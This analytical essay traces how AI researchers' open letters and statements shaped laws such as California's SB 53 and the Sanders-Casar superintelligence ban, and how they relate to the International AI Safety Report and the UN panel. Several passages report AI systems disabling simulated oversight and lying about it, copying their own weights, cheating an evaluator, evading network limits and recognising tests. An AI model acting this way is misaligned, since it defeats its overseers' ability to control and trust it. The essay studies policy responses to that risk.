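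Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. A press release from Wiener's State Senate office lists the group's leaders as including Li, who had publicly criticized the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The group's report counts as a formal assessment.

The working group published its final report in June 2025, drawing on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. One case was the tobacco industry, where companies had hidden what they knew about the harm their products did. From this the group could argue for disclosure without relying on any estimate of the risk from AI, because if companies know more about a danger than the public does, making them publish their assessments is useful whether the danger proves large or small. The letters' signatories had argued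 that the risks were severe enough to justify SB 1047. The working group did not endorse any bill, but it explained which rules would produce the evidence that regulators lacked.

Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which at first included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he added the working group's findings in July, the month after the group published them, and suggests that the group's report "perhaps gave the green light". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

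| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required and published | Required and published |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Dropped |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
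| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

Three documents link SB 53 to the working group. The law's findings, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), name the group, and a later analysis for the California State Assembly says that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". That analysis also mentions catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of", but only to explain the purpose of SB 1047, and it does not identify the experts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also traces key elements of the law to the working group. It notes that the law mirrors a New York bill, which that state's governor signed in December 2025.

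The working group mostly helped legislators choose among existing ideas. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Companies also influenced the choice, since SB 53 "codifies" safety practices that some of them had adopted voluntarily, according to Wiener's press release. The surviving provisions were largely ones that the leading companies could meet without changing much.

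The bill also became harder to update as the technology changes. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general update the definitions that decide which companies the law covers. Under the final version, a state department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill the letters supported, and the law that followed lacks its strongest parts. The letters may still have contributed to his decision to convene a working group of other scientists. Three of the world's best-known AI scientists had called the bill a bare minimum, which gave him a reason to show that he took the subject seriously. But his veto message does not attribute the working group to that pressure, and the large majorities that passed the bill in the legislature would have given him much the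 same reason.

California's incident-reporting rule differs greatly from the one scientists requested later, in October 2026. They wanted reports of every security incident involving a containment failure. California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer only in certain circumstances. If a company's model broke into another firm's servers during a test but hurt no one, the company might not have to report it.

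### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because these protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

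Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the company releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, a statute that protects reports of lawbreaking may not protect her when she tells a regulator.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies, not governments, for four promises: to enter no agreements that forbid criticism over risks; to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

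SB 53 meets much of this request. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Companies may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest must provide an anonymous internal channel for them. But the law protects only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and it does not cover disclosures to the press. The engineer in the example would be protected if she tested models for dangerous abilities and wrote to the attorney general, but she might not be if she worked on the model's speed or spoke to a newspaper.

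The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 already contained some of these protections, so they probably did not originate with the letter. The letter did supply first-hand evidence of the problem, and some of its signatories also supported SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, and Lessig advised the employees without charge.

The federal equivalent is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced on 15 May with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers violations of federal law as well as failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, so it would close the gap the employees described. Workers whose company retaliates could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

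*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, gives the employees' main complaint as the reason for the bill, which is that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from speaking to the government. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as drafted, has no findings that could have named a source.

Grassley could have learned of the problem without the letter. Journalists had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, a few weeks before it, and whistleblowers complained about the agreements to federal regulators and to Grassley's office that July. The letter was part of a wider campaign by insiders, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign.

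The Senate sent the federal bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Sen. Chuck Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter recorded no further action as of June 2026. Twenty-two groups had by then written to the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

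### Congress quotes the letters but passes little

Congress was already discussing strict measures before the extinction statement came out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Bengio and Russell, who had signed both of that spring's warnings, testified in July. Their invitation shows that senators wanted to hear from signatories, though both men would have been obvious witnesses on AI even if they hadn't signed.

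In April 2024 four senators from both parties, led by Mitt Romney, published a framework for extreme AI risks. It covered the risk of AI helping people make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons but not the risk of losing control of AI, so it addressed only some of the signatories' concerns. Romney and several colleagues turned it into a bill that December, which lapsed when the session ended two weeks later.

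A later testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, went further. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would have the government test advanced systems for loss of control and for "scheming behavior", such as hiding their abilities from operators. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the government would also prepare options for the most extreme cases, including potential nationalization. The bill covers superintelligence, but it came about three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence, so that statement did not bring the idea to Congress.

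The clearest use of researchers' statements in a federal bill is in one on a different subject, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill names the March 2023 pause letter in its findings and quotes it at length. It then quotes the demand of the Statement on Superintelligence, attributing it to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders". It does not quote the extinction statement.

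In the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, Sen. Bernie Sanders relied much more on business leaders than on scientists. Of the ten people whose warnings or plans open the bill's findings, only Hinton is a researcher who neither runs a company nor has a reported fortune. The bill names only three of the pause letter's signatories, Elon Musk and two other technology entrepreneurs. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also names Bengio and Russell.

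The moratorium would stop the construction of large data centres until Congress passes laws on pre-release review of AI products, jobs, electricity bills, the environment and local consent. Neither group of signatories requested this. The pause letter was about training powerful models and did not mention electricity bills. Fewer data centres would eventually slow training, but companies could keep using the ones they have. Sanders used the statements to justify a policy that also had several other purposes.

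His next bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was much closer to the Statement on Superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

| | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of ban | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Permanent |
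| Superintelligence | AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Less capable AI | No restriction | Pause on advanced systems until a new department has staff and rules |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Other countries | Not specified | US government to seek international agreements |

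The bill copies the central demand but drops both conditions for lifting the ban. It also covers more systems, because a system could exceed people at most tasks long before it outperformed all of them at nearly everything. The summary that accompanied the announcement, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had used an even broader definition that included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

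The pause more closely resembles the one requested in the March 2023 letter, but has no six-month limit. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A company that wanted to build such systems after the pause would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

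Another provision of the bill resembles the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. It would ban any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction and deceive humans, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Those four match the scientists' limits on self-improvement, cyberattacks, weapons and deception. But company safety frameworks had long contained similar lists, and the sponsors do not mention Beijing in their published explanations.

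Sanders had quoted the demand in the Statement on Superintelligence six months earlier, and his ban probably came from it, but the summer's containment failures seem to have prompted him to propose it. His office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention any researcher statement. It describes the failures in detail and accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of breaking promises to stop if their models became unsafe. When he introduced the bill, Sanders said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." Like António Guterres in 2023, he presented a warning about a risk as a statement of fact.

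Employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, and reports that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress.

Some people who want stricter AI rules have rejected the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. According to Roll Call, the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

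Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill forbids anyone to possess a system that can hack into computers or automate research, and its sponsors said that today's models can do both. The objection is strong against the bill's drafting but weaker against its purpose, since the sponsors do want to stop the most advanced work. But a system people already depend on is much harder to ban than one nobody has built, and the 2025 signatories had asked only for a ban on systems that did not yet exist.

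In November 2026 Casar proposed a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican votes. According to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help with research. The organisers of the red lines call had also been asking for a limit on self-improvement. Given the timing, the METR estimate is more likely than the call to have prompted him, although the idea of such a limit goes back at least to Asilomar.

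### Europe's law borrowed from a summit

The EU's AI Act of 2024 begins with 180 recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules. None of them mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement, but they cite 2019 ethics guidelines from an expert group that the European Commission had appointed.

One recital on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act says that "international approaches" have identified risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...". The second phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a summit in November 2023, about a month before the EU's negotiators reached their deal on the Act. Researchers had raised the concern about control for years, but the recital took its wording from the declaration. How much credit the 2023 statements deserve for the recital depends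 on how much they influenced the summit.

Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, after consulting companies and campaigners. Bengio was appointed to chair one of the working groups, which gave him influence over the code. The code gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

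He was also chairing the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition came out during the drafting. The code's attention to loss of control could reflect that report, the wording of the Act or the views he had expressed as a signatory. Because he was involved in all of this, comparing the texts cannot show which. Still, his official position gave him a say over the code's wording, which signing a statement could not. The other drafters and the companies could argue with him about it, and Meta refused to sign the finished code.

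### Whether narrow requests did better

On first sight, legislators seem to have passed narrow requests and left broad ones alone.

| Measure | Researcher statement named | Match with a researchers' request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 resolution | Yes, reprinted in full | Complete, but without duties | Adopted |
| SB 1047 | None in the later committee analyses | Researchers' letters backed the whole bill | Vetoed |
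| SB 53 | No; findings name the working group | Substantial on whistleblowers | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Substantial | In committee at last report |
| Data centre moratorium | Two | Slight | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Central demand, without its conditions | Not passed |
| EU AI Act | No | Partial, on general-purpose models | In force |

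There is little evidence for that pattern. Only one enacted law in the table, California's SB 53, closely matches a narrow request from researchers, and legislators had been working on whistleblower protection before the researchers asked for it. New York's law resembles California's too closely to count as an independent second case. The EU's AI Act is a counterexample, because it is broad and still passed.

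The federal whistleblower bill is the best test of whether breadth was the main obstacle, because it is narrow, would cost little and is supported by senators from both parties. It has not left committee. Congress has passed very little on AI. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Which legislature took up the researchers' requests seems to have mattered at least as much as how much they asked for.

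Whether a request becomes law may depend more on how much it demands of companies than on how broad it is. The Asilomar principles were extremely broad, and California adopted them easily because they required nothing. SB 1047's requirements that companies publish plans and report accidents survived, but the provisions that would have let outsiders check their work or stopped a release did not. A researcher drafting the next letter could conclude that small requests are safer, or equally that it is better to have a bill ready when a governor needs one.

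## Whether statements come before or after official assessments

Researchers' statements came before official assessments on some claims and after them on others. The extinction statement came 20 months before the first full International AI Safety Report. The Singapore Consensus followed that report by about three months and drew on it. In October 2026, scientists published on containment failures three weeks after the UN's scientific panel had examined the main incident.

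### Four claims compared

The earliest official texts in this comparison are several papers on the risks of frontier AI that the British government released in late October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. They are a borderline case of a formal assessment because a single government produced them, while later reviews had an international group of authors.

Governments at the summit then commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Seventy-five experts wrote the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came a year later. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report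 in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in that September.

| Claim | First prominent researcher statement | First formal assessment | Its finding and confidence | First government commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause extinction or loss of control | Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | British papers, October 2023 (borderline); interim report, May 2024 | Experts disagree; likelihood "highly contentious" | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023: cooperate on frontier risks |
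| Some capabilities need red lines or thresholds | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | International AI Safety Report, most explicitly in February 2026 | Hard to say where a threshold should be | Seoul ministers, May 2024: identify thresholds |
| Some safety research matters most | Singapore Consensus, May 2025 (government-hosted) | Interim report, May 2024 | Existing methods all have limitations; no ranking | Bletchley Declaration: support safety research, without ranking it |
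| Containment failures need common standards and reporting | Scientists' letter, 13 October 2026 | UN panel's brief, 21 September 2026 | Incident reporting is an option; no recommendation | Leaders' call, 21 September 2026: common standards and shared reports |

The table's dates for researchers' statements could be disputed. Researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 agreed that people should plan for existential risks, and the Future of Life Institute attached a list of research priorities to an open letter in January 2015. If the table counted from those texts, researchers' lead over official assessments on extinction would grow to more than six years, and they would be ahead on research priorities instead of behind. The table uses later texts because they belong to the series that governments have been responding to since 2023.

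### How far ahead the extinction statement was

The size of the lead depends on which official text ends the count.

| Official text | Published | Time after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| British risk papers | Late October 2023 | About 5 months |
| Interim International AI Safety Report | May 2024 | Almost 12 months |
| First full report | January 2025 | 20 months |
| Second report | 3 February 2026 | 32 months |
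| UN panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 37 months |
| UN panel's brief | 21 September 2026 | Almost 40 months |

The interim report is probably the fairest endpoint for measuring the lead, because it was the first examination of the claim by an international group with a government mandate. By that measure, the lead was just under a year. The 20-month figure counts to the final report. Governments made their Bletchley commitments without waiting for either report, about six months before the interim one.

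The official wording was more cautious than the signatories'. In one of the British papers, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems, but added that many experts thought it very unlikely. The interim report by Bengio and others found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about the risk from future systems and had no accepted method for estimating its likelihood.

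The disagreement continues, but the evidence has changed. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could describe laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and parameters to new servers. But models still could not reliably complete other steps needed for replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI showed early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

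The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more worried that July. It warned that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody could scientifically guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions.

None of these assessments gave its own probability of extinction. The signatories raised a concern that official reviewers later judged worth studying. The reviewers have since found more evidence of how people might lose control of AI, but have not established that extinction is likely.

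The statement did not mention loss of control either. Two months earlier, the pause letter had asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, so it is the better starting point for that half of the claim.

### Whether the assessments cite the statements

The interim report quotes the extinction statement as an example of leading researchers emphasising the danger, and notes that several hundred AI researchers had signed it. It adds that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The report calls the actual risk highly contentious and says that "the opinions of scientists cannot replace this research".

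This is probably the most careful official use of the statement so far, because the writers treated it as evidence of what some researchers believe, not as established fact. Its influence is also modest, since the quotation fills one sentence near the end of a section that otherwise relies on mathematical models, experiments and published arguments.

Reviewers seem to have had less use for the statement in later assessments. The loss-of-control section of the 2026 report does not quote it and attributes the belief that extinction is plausible to "some" experts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research for its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Reviewers had less reason to cite a signed statement once they had experiments and a real incident to examine.

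The Singapore Consensus does quote the statement, but only as one view among several. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often all the assessments refer to researchers' statements, so these examples show only how the most relevant sections treat these statements.

### Red lines and the missing threshold

The Beijing red lines and the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds both came before the first full International AI Safety Report. That report described company plans to add safeguards when new evidence of danger appears. The second edition addressed the difficulty more directly.

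Bengio and colleagues listed thresholds among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. They found it difficult to say at what point a model would be dangerous enough "to warrant mandatory mitigation". Even if governments agreed on a threshold, evaluators might not know when a model had crossed it, because several abilities could combine in ways that nobody understands well.

Suppose a regulator bans models that can copy themselves without permission. One model can write the necessary code but cannot rent a server, and another can rent a server but usually fails to install itself. Neither violates the ban alone, but they might together. The assessment described this kind of problem, while the Beijing scientists had named the ability they wanted to prohibit and left most of the testing to be worked out.

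Official reviewers could assess only the facts behind the red lines, so their assessments did not simply confirm or reject the lines themselves. Their evidence about replication and deception suggests that the Beijing scientists chose sensible things to worry about, but it does not show that a fixed prohibition would work better than the thresholds companies set for themselves.

Those company thresholds have become common. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. The UN panel noted in July 2026 that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their internal limits. On thresholds, the companies acted before both the assessors and the Beijing scientists.

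### Research priorities, where the assessment came first

On research priorities, the official assessment more clearly came first. The interim report had a chapter on technical ways to reduce risks, such as training safer models and monitoring them in use. The full report expanded on this in January 2025, about three months before the Singapore Consensus.

The second edition of the Consensus likewise followed the second International AI Safety Report, by five months. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an "agenda-focused complement" to the report. The description fits, since the report covers what researchers know and the Consensus proposes what they should study next.

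For example, the February report found that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The July text from Singapore added to this by making it a priority to develop tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

The Consensus benefited from coming after the January 2025 report. If the researchers had met before the report was published, they would have had to argue about the evidence as well as the agenda, and two days would hardly have been enough. But the Consensus should not count as an early warning, because it described few dangers that the report had not already covered.

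### Containment failures and the UN's warning

The UN panel published its preliminary report less than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* puts the disclosure five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. The panel then took two months to produce its brief, and the 420 scientists took 12 weeks to publish their letter.

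The UN panel's brief covers events between May and July 2026, when AI agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

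The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is more dramatic. It reports the panel's finding that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them, the panel reasons, so a measure that works today could fail later. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, added that researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

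The second International AI Safety Report had used nearly the same three conditions in February, but it judged then that AI posed no immediate risk of this kind. Although the incident was new and serious evidence, some of the seemingly large shift over seven months comes from differing definitions of loss of control. Under the report's definition, people have lost control only if regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. The UN panel's definition is easier to meet, because it requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

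The panel also reviewed how aviation, medicine and other high-risk fields use incident reports and independent scrutiny. It observed that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every pattern. That observation, published 22 days before the scientists' letter, is a good argument for the shared registry they wanted. The international leaders' call for shared reporting came out on the same day as the brief, so neither can have been a response to the other's publication.

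The scientists therefore raised the general idea later than the panel, but they were more specific about the remedy, since the panel offered options without choosing between them. Researchers had already raised incident reporting in general in the first Singapore Consensus.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief presents a company's poor security and oversight as a mystery about the model. In their view, the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They think holding companies liable would be a sufficient remedy and would not rely on a disputed story about catastrophe.

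The panel acknowledged this explanation. In its press release, it calls neglected cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident, and the brief discusses liability law. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the emphasis matters. A government will tend to fund alignment research if it sees misalignment, and to look at its liability laws if it sees negligence. A panel can influence that choice through the case it selects and the words it uses, even if it recommends nothing.

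### Why the lead is getting shorter

In May 2023 no international body had a mandate to assess the risks of frontier AI, so any prominent warning from researchers at the time was bound to come before an official international assessment. The signatories were early partly because of this gap and partly because of their foresight.

Assessments also take much longer to produce. An open letter needs an agreed text and signatures, while the first full report had to take account of comments from 30 countries, companies and campaign groups. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were far better than those of earlier systems, and Bengio had to add a note saying that the risks might have changed.

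The report's leaders responded by publishing shorter updates between editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep pace. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the first two updates to 15 October and 25 November 2025, less than six weeks apart.

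The UN panel has been even faster. It first met on 3 March 2026, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published its preliminary report four months later. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. With two bodies now able to respond within months, researchers will find it harder to be first to warn about frontier AI. They may still be first on military AI, which is outside the UN panel's mandate.

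There is another reason besides speed to publish a warning before an assessment. Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late, while those that act early may choose the wrong measures. If this is right, an informed warning is useful for a time even though no careful reviewer could confirm it yet. But the same reasoning would excuse any early warning, including a mistaken one, so governments still have to judge the arguments behind each warning.

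### Shared authors and shared causes

Bengio's activities in autumn 2026 show how closely the statements and assessments are connected. On 21 September the panel he co-chairs published a brief that made no recommendations. Two days later, at the UN Security Council, he called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat", according to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Three weeks later he signed the scientists' letter.

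His role on the panel allowed all of this, but a government that heard from the panel, the Security Council speaker and the signatories had not heard from three independent sources.

The overlap goes well beyond him. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members have had named roles in the International AI Safety Report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the International AI Safety Report. That report's interim version quotes the extinction statement and thanks Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

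This does not mean that the assessments restate the signatories' views. Arvind Narayanan has been an adviser on the International AI Safety Report and Sayash Kapoor has been a writer on it, and both are computer scientists well known for their scepticism about predictions of superintelligence. Most of the UN panel's members had no named role in that report, and their fields include children's rights, agriculture and journalism. The wording of the texts also differs. Bengio signed a sentence that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war, but the writers he led wrote only that experts disagree. If he had been able to write his own opinion into the report, it would probably have sounded more like the statement.

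Agreement between the joint statements and the official assessments would be more informative if a group whose leaders had not signed any of the statements reviewed the same evidence and reached a similar conclusion.

The dates are also poor evidence that the statements caused the assessments. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report five months after the extinction statement, but ChatGPT's success, the release of GPT-4 and lobbying by companies had come before both. The quotation in the interim report cannot show whether the statements led to the report, because the writers added the quotation after governments had asked for the report.

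The fourth claim has the same problem, but with the order reversed. The scientists' letter came three weeks after the UN brief, but the brief probably did not prompt it, since both groups were responding to the same break-in.

### What happened with DNA and the climate

Biologists' warnings about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, led to rules faster than AI researchers' warnings have. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with it. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines 16 months later, in June 1976.

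There is good reason to credit the scientists in this case, because the guidelines used the meeting's main idea and Berg's group had asked the NIH to set up the committee that drafted them. But the people at Asilomar had advantages that AI researchers lack. They ran the experiments and could stop them, and most did while they waited for the rules. The NIH paid for much of the research, so it could attach conditions to its grants without a new law. Most signatories of the AI statements have no say over what OpenAI or Google trains, and those companies do not depend on government research grants.

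Even the NIH guidelines that came out of Asilomar applied only to publicly funded research, and private companies could choose whether to follow them. In AI, private companies do most of the work that worries the signatories.

The order of events in climate science was closer to that in AI. In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met at Villach, Austria, at the invitation of two UN agencies and an international science council. They warned that greenhouse gases could warm the world more in the first half of the 21st century than at any time in human history, and urged governments to consider a treaty. The same two agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988.

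People moved between the two roles then as well. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, led the scientific review that the Villach meeting relied on and later became the IPCC's first chairman. The causes of the IPCC's creation are also hard to separate. In *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1998), Shardul Agrawala traces the panel's design partly to disagreements within the US government, where some officials did not want to leave the assessment to independent scientists. A severe US drought in the summer of 1988 added to the political pressure.

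Governments commissioned an official AI assessment five months after the extinction statement, a much shorter wait than climate scientists had. But climate scientists had decades of measurements and physical models that let them estimate a range for future warming. AI assessors have no comparable way to calculate the chance of losing control of AI, so even a better-funded panel might be unable to give governments the number they want.

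Governments also have less of a stake in the AI reports than in the IPCC's. Their delegates approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which is slow and can weaken the language, but makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings afterwards. The people who write the AI reports have full discretion over the content, and no government has to accept it.

Governments' freedom to disregard official assessments, much as they can open letters, matters most in the United States, whose government has the most power over frontier AI companies. Its Commerce Department supplied a member of the expert panel for the first International AI Safety Report, but the country is not listed among those that nominated experts for the second. In February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel, while 117 voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first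 global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).
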